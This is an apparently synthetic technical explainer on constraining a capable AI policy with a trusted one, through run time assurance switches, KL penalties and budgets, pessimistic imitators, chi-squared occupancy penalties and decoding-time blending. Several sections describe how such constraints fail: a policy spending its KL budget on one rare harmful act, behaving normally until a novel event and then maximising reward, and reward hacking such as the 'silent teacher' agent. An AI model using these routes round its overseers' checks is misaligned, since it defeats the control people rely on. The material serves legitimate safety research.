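# Hard switching and soft blending: constraining a capable policy with a trusted one

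## What it means to constrain a capable policy with a trusted one

In machine learning and control engineering, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the idea with a thermostat, whose policy might be to switch the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F. In a language model's policy, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. People who train such models often treat the prompt as the situation and the whole response as one action instead.

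The policy that does a job best is often one that nobody can fully trust. It may be a neural network too complicated to verify, or its training may have rewarded something slightly different from what its designers wanted. The designers may also have a second policy that does the job less well but that they are confident will avoid certain disasters. Constraining the capable policy with the trusted one means using the trusted policy to limit what the capable one does, while keeping as much of its useful performance as possible.

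Fighter jets already use a trusted policy to constrain a capable one. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the incident to introduce run time assurance, the engineering practice of monitoring a controller and overriding it when it is about to do something unsafe. In this case the pilot was the capable policy, and the automatic system was the trusted one, which could perform only one manoeuvre and could not have flown the mission.

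"Trusted" has a narrow meaning here. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), which studies language models trained to maximise a reward, assumes only that the trusted policy avoids the particular bad outcomes at issue. NASA engineers Dutle, Muñoz and Crespo (2024) use the word in much the same way when they describe a design that gives control to a "trusted controller" when an untrusted one violates a safety property. A trusted policy may be slow, clumsy and wrong about most things. Trust on one point also doesn't carry over to another, since a manoeuvre that reliably avoids the ground may still cause a collision with another aircraft.

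"Capable" also has a narrow meaning. A capable policy does better on some measure of the task, and that measure can be inaccurate. Lambert describes the usual failure, over-optimisation, in which a model keeps improving on its training reward while the quality people cared about peaks and then declines.

### A running example

An invented case with four actions is enough to compare most mechanisms. Training maximises the measured reward, a score that mistakenly ranks the harmful action C above the good action B.

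| Action | Description | Measured reward | Trusted policy | Capable policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | slow, safe | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| B | fast, good | 0.9 | 0.0899 | 0.45 |
| C | fast, harmful | 1.0 | 0.0001 | 0.50 |
| D | do nothing | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Average reward | | | 0.531 | 0.930 |

The averages weight each reward by the probability of its action. The capable policy's average is much higher, but 0.500 of its 0.930 comes from C. The remaining 0.430 is less than the trusted policy's average, which comes almost entirely from harmless actions. The capable policy is worth having because of the probability it gives to B. A policy that always played B would score 0.9 and harm nobody, and a good constraint should bring the system close to that.

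The trusted policy is also imperfect. It plays C once in 10,000 times, and several mechanisms depend heavily on that probability being above zero.

### Checker, fallback and combination rule

Almost any scheme of this kind has three parts. A checker tests whether an action, output or request is permitted. A fallback, which can be a safe action, a backup controller or another model, takes over when the check fails. A combination rule uses both to determine the action the system takes.

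In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) find the same structure in robotics, where the parts are called the monitor, fallback policy and intervention scheme. An ASTM aviation standard (2021) describes a safety monitor that disengages a complex function and starts a recovery function. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) applies the structure to conversation, with a monitor that predicts whether an AI system's next message to a person will lead to harm.

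The combination rule is what separates hard switching from soft blending. In hard switching, each action comes wholly from the permitted choices of the capable policy or wholly from the fallback. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, write the usual form as a test on a safety margin Δ, which depends on the situation *s* and the proposed action:

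$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{capable}} & \text{if } \Delta(s, a_{\text{capable}}) > \Delta_{\min} \\ a_{\text{fallback}}(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A system can also run the check before the capable policy chooses. The checker then supplies a permitted set, the actions it allows in that situation, and the capable policy picks from the set. (A shield is a checker that computes this set from a model of the environment, so as to block actions that lead to violations now or later.)

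In soft blending, the system draws or computes each action from a combination in which both policies have weight. For actions that are numbers, such as a steering angle, Cao and colleagues use a weighted average:

$$a = (1 - \lambda(s))\, a_{\text{capable}} + \lambda(s)\, a_{\text{trusted}}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda(s) \le 1$$

The weight λ serves as the checker. In their design, it rises with the estimated risk, so the trusted policy takes over gradually as danger approaches. A designer can also fix λ, but then there is no check, and the trusted policy has the same influence in every situation. If λ can only be 0 or 1, the formula becomes a hard switch.

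Choosing between the two policies at random also counts as soft blending, even though each action comes from only one policy. The choice doesn't depend on any evaluation of the action, and both policies keep their weight in every situation.

Some schemes fit neither description. A common one in robotics replaces the capable policy's command with the nearest command that passes the check, which may be one that neither policy proposed. Cao and colleagues classify this as a binary intervention, while *RTAEval* (2023), a framework for testing run time assurance, describes a widely used version as blending the safe and untrusted inputs. Both are partly right, but "editing" is a better name than either.

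Many writers also use "hard" and "soft" to describe the strength of a guarantee, which is separate from how a system composes its actions. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), for instance, places methods on a range from hard ones, which strictly keep the system inside a safe region, to soft ones, which tolerate violations but penalize them. A hard switch with a bad checker guarantees very little, while some soft blends have a provable bound.

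### Measuring the distance between two policies

Soft methods need a measure of how far one policy has moved from another. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence: the average log-ratio between two policies' probabilities, taken over what the first policy does. For policies P and Q it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For the capable policy measured against the trusted one, the four actions contribute as follows:

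- A: 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.90) = −0.14
- B: 0.45 × ln(0.45 / 0.0899) = 0.72
- C: 0.50 × ln(0.50 / 0.0001) = 4.26
- D: 0, because the capable policy never plays it

The total is 4.84 nats, of which C contributes 88 per cent. Cohen and colleagues interpret the divergence by imagining an observer who sees the actions and wonders which of the two policies is producing them. If it is the capable one, the divergence is the average evidence that each action gives for that. Here 4.84 nats corresponds to multiplying the odds in favour of the capable policy by about 126.

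The divergence depends on the order of the two policies. In this example, the divergence from the trusted policy to the capable one is infinite because the trusted policy sometimes does nothing and the capable policy always acts, even though this difference is harmless. Language-model training mostly uses the order in the calculation above, from the capable policy to the trusted one, which gives a large divergence when the new policy often does what the old one almost never did. According to Lambert, most systems that learn from human feedback in 2026 penalise this divergence from a reference model.

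Cohen and colleagues stress another useful property of this direction. If the trusted policy gives an outcome zero probability, so does any policy at a finite divergence from it. This doesn't rule out outcomes to which the trusted policy gives even a small positive probability, such as the 0.0001 in the table.

### When the constraint applies, and over what span

A constraint can act while the capable policy is learning, while it is in use, or both. The KL penalty in language-model training acts only during learning, and the finished network answers without a reference model. *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (2026) states that its baseline policy also helps only during training, that the result is a standalone network that nothing overrides, and that the method does not guarantee that the network respects any safety constraint.

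Run-time constraints stay in place and act on each decision, including in situations that training never covered. Some settings need protection during both training and execution, because a robot learning in a real workshop can hurt someone on its first day. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reserve "provably safe" for methods whose guarantee holds during learning as well as afterwards. The 2025 review recommends combining soft shaping in training with a hard filter at execution.

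A per-step constraint limits each action separately, while a whole-episode constraint limits the total over a run, such as one conversation. For language models, the KL divergence of a whole run is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, so a designer can set a limit either way. Cohen and colleagues gave their agents KL budgets of 10 or 20 nats per conversation, and they advise practitioners to think in totals.

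The running example shows why when the same four-way choice comes up a hundred times. Playing C once with certainty uses ln(1 / 0.0001), or 9.21 nats. A limit of 10 nats for the whole episode therefore lets the capable policy commit one deliberate act of harm at a moment it chooses, while faithfully imitating the trusted policy at every other step. A limit of 0.1 nats per step adds up to the same 10 nats but rules this out, because it holds the probability of C to about 2.3 per cent at any one step. Even so, a policy that used the full allowance on C at every step would have about a 90 per cent chance of playing it at least once in the hundred.

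To be sound, a hard check applied at each step must also account for what could happen later. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. A check on the car's present position would pass it because it has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid the crash. In the scheme of Krasowski and colleagues, the checker approves an action only if every state it might lead to is safe and, until the episode ends, still offers an approved action. The system must also start from a state with at least one approved action.

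### Four questions for every mechanism

The guarantee may hold on average, with a given probability or at every step, and it always has conditions. Wang and colleagues give three for the filters used in robotics: the system must start inside a region that the fallback can keep safe, the filter must reject every action that fails the monitor, and the fallback's own actions must pass. None of these conditions depends on the capable policy. Hobbs and colleagues regard this as the main attraction of run time assurance, because engineers can replace or retrain the capable controller without repeating the safety proof.

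The *capability cost* is the task performance lost compared with the capable policy acting alone. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) points out that safety alone is easy to achieve, because a checker can reject everything. In the running example, a system that always played D would never do harm but would earn nothing. When the reward is faulty, a drop in measured reward may not be a real loss. Replacing the capable policy, which scores 0.930, with one that always plays B lowers the measured reward by 0.030 but loses nothing that anyone wanted.

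Residual influence is the control over outcomes that the capable policy keeps after it is constrained. Some must remain, because the extra performance comes from it. The concern is influence over things the checker does not examine, or influence right at the edge of what it allows. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) illustrates the edge problem. Corrections that stayed close to the robot's original command left considerably more hazard than backing away did, with no measurable gain in task success, probably because a small correction can leave the load near the boundary.

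Flaws in the trusted parts can undermine both hard and soft methods. Under NASA guidance, a run time assurance scheme must itself earn trust before deployment. Hobbs and colleagues warn that if the checker's model differs from the real system, guarantees derived from the model no longer hold. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists other possible failures, including stale sensor readings and corrections that the system cannot carry out. Krasowski and colleagues permit only false alarms, because refusing a safe action reduces performance but passing an unsafe one breaks the guarantee. Soft methods have a further weakness when they use a learned imitation in place of the trusted policy itself. Cohen and colleagues prove that a policy and the original trusted policy can both be arbitrarily close to the imitation while the policy's divergence from the original is infinite.

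## KL penalties and KL budgets

Training can hold a capable policy to a trusted one by subtracting the KL divergence between them from the reward. For a trusted policy *q* and a reward *r*, it then searches for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, q)$$

The coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence. In language-model training, *q* is usually a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began, and engineers call it the reference policy.

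Exactly one policy maximises this expression, and it has a simple formula:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{q(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y q(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Each action keeps its trusted probability, multiplied by an exponential of its reward, and Z rescales the total to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves this by substituting π* into the objective, which then becomes

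$$\beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best choice. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum another way, by setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero. At the optimum, the reward minus β times the log-ratio is the same for every action, so a high-reward action gains probability until the penalty cancels its extra reward.

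An action with zero probability under the trusted policy stays at zero, as it must whenever the KL divergence is finite. Under the formula, training can make any other action at most exp(reward range / β) times as likely as before, because Z is an average of the exponentials and can't be smaller than the smallest of them. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, that limit is e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

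In the running example, the optimum changes with β as follows:

| β | A (slow, safe) | B (fast, good) | C (harmful) | Average measured reward | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trusted policy | 0.90 | 0.0899 | 0.0001 | 0.531 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.155 | 0.843 | 0.0025 | 0.838 | 1.62 |
| 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.989 | 0.0081 | 0.899 | 2.39 |
| 0.02 | 0.000 | 0.858 | 0.142 | 0.914 | 2.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.000 | 0.039 | 0.961 | 0.996 | 8.78 |

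The row for β = 0.05 is close to what a designer would want. The policy plays B almost all the time and C less than 1 per cent of the time, although C is still 81 times more likely than before. But the designer can't tell from anything measurable that β should go no lower. Lowering it from 0.05 to 0.02 adds 0.015 to the average reward and about half a nat to the divergence, while C becomes 17 times more likely. C overtakes B when β falls just below 0.015. That threshold depends on how rare C is and how much the reward overrates it, and a designer who knew both would correct the reward instead of tuning β.

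Finding such an error by sampling is hard. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyse a similar case, in which a model produces bad outputs so rarely that an automated judge that overrates them still looks accurate on typical outputs. Suppose 100 bad outputs together make up one in 10,000 of the model's outputs, and each expert label corrects the judge only on the labelled output. Their theorem implies that even after 700,000 labels on the original model's outputs, a strongly optimised policy would, with 95 per cent probability, still give at least a tenth of its probability to bad outputs. They propose drawing the outputs for labelling from a distribution that covers what the policy might favour under any plausible correction of the judge. About 1,500 labels then suffice. On clinical notes and a sycophancy task, correcting the judge this way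 reduced reward hacking, whereas correcting it on the original model's outputs didn't.

### Budgets, and why an average is a weak limit

A KL budget sets a maximum divergence instead of a penalty coefficient β. For an exact optimiser the two are interchangeable, since each binding budget corresponds to some β. A budget of 2.39 nats gives the 0.05 row of the table, and one of 5 nats gives C a probability of about 0.48. A training algorithm can adjust β as it runs, raising it when the divergence is over the limit and lowering it when the divergence is under. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) does this with a limit on divergence from expert demonstrations.

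A KL budget limits divergence regardless of the scale of the reward, but the effect of a KL penalty depends on that scale. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by ten, so a penalty that was adequate early in training may be too small to matter once the policy finds a strategy that earns much more reward. Cohen and colleagues had this problem with a fixed penalty per token. A low penalty eventually stopped constraining the agent, and one high enough to matter later prevented the agent from starting to learn.

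Both limit an average, though, and an average is a poor defence against rare events. Suppose the trusted policy causes some disaster with probability one in a million, and the budget is 10 nats. The highest probability *p* that the disaster can reach satisfies

$$p \ln \frac{p}{10^{-6}} + (1-p) \ln \frac{1-p}{1-10^{-6}} = 10$$

which gives *p* of about 0.76. The disaster has become 760,000 times likelier. If the limit of 10 nats applied to every outcome's log-ratio separately, nothing could become more than e¹⁰ times likelier, and the same disaster would stay below 0.022. Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling limit the ratio in this second way.

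Language-model training usually applies the penalty token by token, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). At each token, training subtracts β times the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for the token that the policy chose, and the reward arrives at the end of the response. These differences add up over the response, so a "per-token penalty" usually penalizes their total and doesn't limit the difference at any one token.

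A policy can therefore change a short but important stretch of text with only a small KL penalty. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) examines models that train without answer keys and earn reward when their answer agrees with the majority of their own attempts. Such a model can score well by always giving the same answer. The KL penalty does little to prevent this because the answer may be only a few tokens long, whereas collapsing the reasoning would incur a penalty that grows with its length. The proposed remedy removes both the reward signal and the KL term from the answer tokens, so training can act only on the reasoning.

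### When the reference is an imitation

All of this assumes that the designer can compute the trusted policy's probabilities. If the trusted policy is a group of careful people, the designer has only records of what they did, and must train a model to predict what they would do. Cohen and colleagues ask whether a policy that stays close to this model's predictions also stays close to how the people would act.

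A policy close to the imitation need not be close to the people it imitates, because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose the people never play C, and the 0.0001 in the table is probability the imitation gives it by mistake. This error adds only about 0.0001 nats to the imitation's training loss, because prediction training penalises it only for giving too little probability to what people do. A policy identical to the imitation then has zero divergence from the imitation but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes plays C and they never do.

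An accurate imitation would have fewer such errors, so one might expect the problem to shrink with more data. The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues gives a reason to doubt this. It concerns an idealised Bayesian imitator known as Solomonoff induction, which averages the predictions of every possible computer program. A program's starting weight halves with each extra bit of length, and programs gain or lose weight according to how well they predict the data. Suppose the imitator has learned from trusted people and then an event occurs that has never happened before. For any target below the highest achievable reward, there is a policy that beats the target and stays within a fixed divergence of the imitator. The bound is Δ ln 2 nats, where Δ is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the reward, the event and the target. The argument runs as follows:

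1. Take any program in the imitator's mixture and add an instruction to behave as before until the event happens, and to maximise reward from then on.
2. The addition makes the program Δ bits longer, so the altered version starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.
3. Until the event, both versions make identical predictions. No amount of data can favour the original over the altered one.
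4. The same holds for every program in the mixture. When the event arrives, at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight is therefore on the prediction that the people will start maximising reward.
5. A policy that does maximise reward can be at most 2^Δ times likelier to take any course of action than the imitator, which bounds the divergence.

The bound doesn't depend on how long the policy runs afterwards, how much data the imitator had, or how cautious the people it imitated were. With more data, some of the simple events will already have happened, but new ones, such as a particular date, keep coming. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A policy can save its whole budget for such an event.

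It is less clear how worrying this is for real systems. Solomonoff induction is not computable, and the theorem proves that a bad policy fits within the budget, not that training would find it. Nobody knows how large Δ would be for a particular neural network. The argument also relies on the premise that near-maximal reward is dangerous, which Cohen and colleagues take from earlier work on misspecified rewards. But the basic weakness doesn't depend on the idealisation, because a good predictor should give some probability to many possibilities in unfamiliar situations, and an optimiser can exploit any of them.

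Replacing KL with total variation distance, the total amount of probability moved, would make things worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only reward-maximising actions gain probability, even when the reference is the trusted policy itself. In the running example, a limit of 0.1 lets training move 0.1 of probability from A and D to C, which raises C from 0.0001 to 0.1001 at a KL divergence of about 0.61 nats. The optimum under a KL limit of the same 0.61 nats moves most of the probability to B and gives C only about 0.001.

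### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also tested the argument on a language model. The agent played a teacher talking to a student, and Mixtral, an open-weight model, wrote the student's lines. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive the reply was. An episode lasted 256 tokens. The reference policy was also Mixtral, so the agent initially wrote the teacher's lines as Mixtral would.

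Since fixed penalties had failed, they built the KL budget into the agent. At each token, the agent chose what fraction of its remaining budget to use, and the software mixed the agent's preferred distribution with Mixtral's in the proportion that gave that divergence. The software then deducted the log-ratio of the chosen token from the budget. They trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats per episode.

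The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty student reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and a conversation of empty replies fits many rewards into 256 tokens. The agent used most of its KL budget in the first few turns to establish the silence. After that, staying silent added little KL divergence because Mixtral, like any good predictor, assigns high probability to a pattern in the text continuing. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent could also switch from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. With 10 nats, it couldn't guarantee empty replies but often produced them.

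GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the unmodified Mixtral teacher to the 10-nat agent 84.7 per cent of the time and to the 20-nat agent 88.7 per cent of the time. It preferred the 10-nat agent to the 20-nat agent 82.3 per cent of the time. When the researchers doubled the episode length without raising the budget, the average divergence per token fell, but the 10-nat agent was silent no less often and the 20-nat agent was silent more often. They therefore advise considering the total divergence over an episode rather than the average per token.

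The experiment is small. The trainable part of the agent was a single layer on top of Mixtral's internal activations, and Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because it had not learned to earn enough reward. They also acknowledge that the experiment leaves part of the theory untested, since silence is simple in its own right, not because it maximises reward. Still, the budget failed in the predicted way. A policy within 10 nats of Mixtral should resemble something that happens about once in 22,000 conversations. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so the agent was probably further from real teachers than from Mixtral.

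### An imitator that asks for help

They propose changing the imitator. At each step, a pessimistic imitator keeps the predictors that still have substantial weight given the data, and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose it keeps two predictors for the running example. One gives the probabilities in the table, and the other gives 0.93 to A, 0.06 to B, 0 to C and 0.01 to D. The pessimistic imitator then assigns 0.90 to A, 0.06 to B, 0 to C and 0.01 to D. These add up to 0.97, and the remaining 0.03 is the probability that the imitator asks a person what to do.

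If the people's true policy is in the set, the imitator never gives any action more probability than the true policy does. A policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the true policy, so a budget on divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the true policy. The budget also rules out anything the people would never do. With a low enough threshold for membership, the true policy stays in the set forever with probability as close to 1 as the designer likes.

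This approach has considerable drawbacks. The ideal version is intractable, and Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They mention ensembles of models as a possible approximation, but are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant hypothesis. In unfamiliar situations, the policy may have no action within the budget, so a person must be available to help. Requests for help do become rarer, in that the sum of the cubes of their probabilities over all time is finite. A policy that never does anything people wouldn't do also gives up some of the advantage of superhuman ability.

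In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) later obtained a similar guarantee without a divergence limit. Their agent's model of the world includes the possibility of a very large negative reward, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a run of good rewards, the agent therefore judges any novel scheme to be too risky, and when the predicted value drops below a threshold it yields control to a safe mentor. They prove that the optimising policy never triggers a simple, checkable kind of event before a mentor has. This result addresses the unprecedented events of the earlier theorem.

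### Rewards with heavy tails

In the running example, no action can score more than 1. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider rewards without an upper limit and write the measured reward as true value plus error. The outcome depends on how quickly the chance of an extreme error falls as the error grows. A distribution is light-tailed if that chance eventually falls at least as fast as some exponential, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than every exponential.

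If the reward distribution has a heavy tail, a policy can reach any average reward with almost no KL divergence. It can do this by raising the probability of scoring above a high threshold *t* to *c/t*, for some constant *c*, which lifts the average by at least about *c*. The divergence is roughly *c/t* times the log of the factor by which that probability rises. With a heavy tail, the log grows more slowly than *c/t* shrinks, so the divergence approaches zero as *t* increases.

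For example, suppose the chance of a score above *t* is 1/*t*³. Raising the average by 10 requires a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats with a threshold of 1,000, and 0.0003 nats with a threshold of a million. If the chance falls exponentially instead, as e^−*t*, raising the average by 10 requires at least 7.6 nats. A policy using the trick behaves almost exactly like the trusted one except for very rare outputs with absurdly high scores. If those scores come from error, the true value is no better than before.

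To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and with the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, they also scored 16,000 sequences written by a Llama 7B chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that would get extreme scores from Starling. Producing the highest-scoring one 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This is reassuring, because a policy would gain very little reward for that much divergence.

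This is only partly reassuring. The search covered a tiny part of the space of possible sequences. In their theorems, light-tailed error leads to good outcomes only if it is also independent of the true value, and they think real reward models violate this condition. Light tails alone also wouldn't explain the over-optimisation found in earlier experiments. They conclude that the KL term can't by itself account for the success of training on human feedback. Clipping the reward removes heavy tails, but it causes new errors where real stakes are heavy-tailed, as with the profits and losses of a trading agent. A bounded reward also doesn't protect against an action like C, which needs only a small advantage.

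### Penalising the states a policy visits

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose changing both the measure of divergence and what it is applied to. In place of KL they use the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(x)}{q(x)} - 1\right]$$

KL averages the logarithm of the ratio, whereas chi-squared averages the ratio itself and so penalises large increases far more. Suppose a designer sets a limit just loose enough for the policy to play B every time. With KL, the limit is 2.41 nats, and a sufficiently misleading reward could raise the probability of C to 0.33. With chi-squared, the limit is 10.1, which keeps the probability of C below about 0.032. The heavy-tail trick also fails under the chi-squared limit, because the version that had a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million.

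Their second change is to compare the states that the policies reach as well as the actions they choose, because small differences in action can add up to a large difference in the system's final state. They do this with each policy's occupancy measure, which is how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. In their insulin simulator, the reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin, and a policy learned to give slightly smaller doses. Each dose looked ordinary, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

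The supporting theorem assumes that the measured reward has a known correlation ρ with the true reward, over the situations and actions that the trusted policy produces. Let G be the gain in measured reward over the trusted policy, in standard deviations. The gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is then at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho}\left(G - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where χ² compares the two occupancy measures. If this is positive, the true reward has certainly improved. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give a guarantee of this kind.

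They tested the idea in five environments where the true reward was known but hidden from training. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using each method's best penalty strength.

| Environment | Trusted policy | No constraint | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
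| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Every constraint was far better than none. In glucose control and pandemic policy, the KL penalty on actions prevented disaster but did not improve meaningfully on the trusted policy, while the occupancy penalty did. For the chatbot, the results differed little. It writes one response and stops, so occupancy and action penalties are equivalent, and only the switch to chi-squared matters. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ for language-model agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

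The best penalty strength in the table is the one that gave the highest true reward, which a designer normally does not know, although the occupancy methods did well over a fairly wide range of strengths. Occupancy also has no direct formula, so training must estimate it with a second neural network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and errors in that network weaken the constraint. The correlation ρ is also unknown. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* notes that the method optimises one fixed measured reward, and instead trains against the worst reward consistent with a given correlation.

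### What current training does

Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models were KL-regularised to a predictive base model. That is no longer a safe assumption for reasoning models, which learn largely from tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a rule can check whether a response is correct. The standard objective still includes a KL term in papers as recent as *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026), but many published training recipes set its coefficient to zero.

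*DAPO* (2025), an open training system, gives an early and clear justification for dropping the KL penalty. It argues that a model learning to reason at length must move far from where it started, so penalizing that movement is unnecessary. The system also replaces the learned reward model with a check on the final answer, which removes one source of the errors that the penalty was meant to contain. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) also drops the penalty, as does *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), on the grounds that it can do harm when the reward is exact. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), opponents of the penalty also want to save the memory used by the reference model.

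Other developers keep the KL penalty selectively. The report on *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a large open-weight model, describes varying its strength by subject and recommends a weak penalty or none for mathematics.

The experiments suggest that the KL penalty slightly reduces reasoning performance but protects other abilities. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a small model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks was nearly the same with the penalty (53.4 per cent) as without it (54.0). *APO* (2025), which trains models on images and text, found that removing the penalty sped up learning at first, but the unpenalised model's reasoning later declined, and it did worse on general benchmarks throughout. *CARE-RFT* (2026) reports that the penalty preserves factual accuracy and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) but limits gains in mathematics. The penalty grows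 without limit as the reference probability of a token approaches zero. This makes KL attractive for safety but, according to the paper, also limits those gains, because new ways of reasoning often begin with unlikely tokens.

An exact reward also covers only what the rule checks. If correct responses score 1 and all others score 0, a very small β leads to the trusted policy restricted to its correct responses, with their relative probabilities unchanged. If β is zero, every policy that always answers correctly is equally good, including one that has forgotten everything else. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such forgetting can occur because the objective no longer refers to the base model.

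A recipe's KL term may not tie the model to anything trusted. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalises divergence from the recent version of the policy that generated the training data, to keep learning stable. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) periodically replaces the reference with the current policy, so the exponential factors in the optimum multiply from round to round. If training reaches the optimum each time, five rounds at β = 0.05 give the same policy as one round at 0.01. In the running example, with β fixed at 0.05, the probability of C would rise from 0.008 after the first round to 0.96 after the fifth.

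## Averaging and multiplying two models' probabilities during decoding

Applying a KL penalty requires training the capable model. A system can instead combine an already trained capable model with a trusted one during decoding, as long as it can run both and read their probabilities.

To choose the next token, a language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which turns the scores into probabilities. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until it picks a token that marks the end.

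Decoding is the procedure for picking tokens. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the usual rules. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random, often from a shortlist. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. Other methods change the probabilities before the system picks a token, and some use a second model to do it.

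### The average and the product

Suppose the capable policy *p* has weight *w* and the trusted policy *q* has weight 1 − *w*. The weighted average and the weighted product are

$$\pi_{\text{avg}}(x) = w\,p(x) + (1-w)\,q(x), \qquad \pi_{\text{prod}}(x) = \frac{p(x)^w\, q(x)^{1-w}}{Z}$$

where Z rescales the total to 1. A system that averages the two models' logits and then applies the softmax gets the product. This is because a logit is the logarithm of a probability plus a constant, and the constant is the same for every token and cancels in the rescaling. With equal weights, the running example comes out as follows:

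| Action | Trusted | Capable | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (slow, safe) | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.505 |
| B (fast, good) | 0.0899 | 0.45 | 0.270 | 0.479 |
| C (fast, harmful) | 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.017 |
| D (do nothing) | 0.01 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Average measured reward | 0.531 | 0.930 | 0.731 | 0.700 |

Averaging provides no useful safety bound because *q*(*x*) is never negative, so every action keeps a probability of at least *w* × *p*(*x*). C therefore keeps at least 0.25 even if the trusted policy gives it zero. To hold C below one in a thousand, the designer would have to set *w* below 0.002, and the system would then behave almost exactly like the trusted policy. Averaging isn't a good compromise here either, because without the reward from C it earns 0.480, which is less than the trusted policy earns alone.

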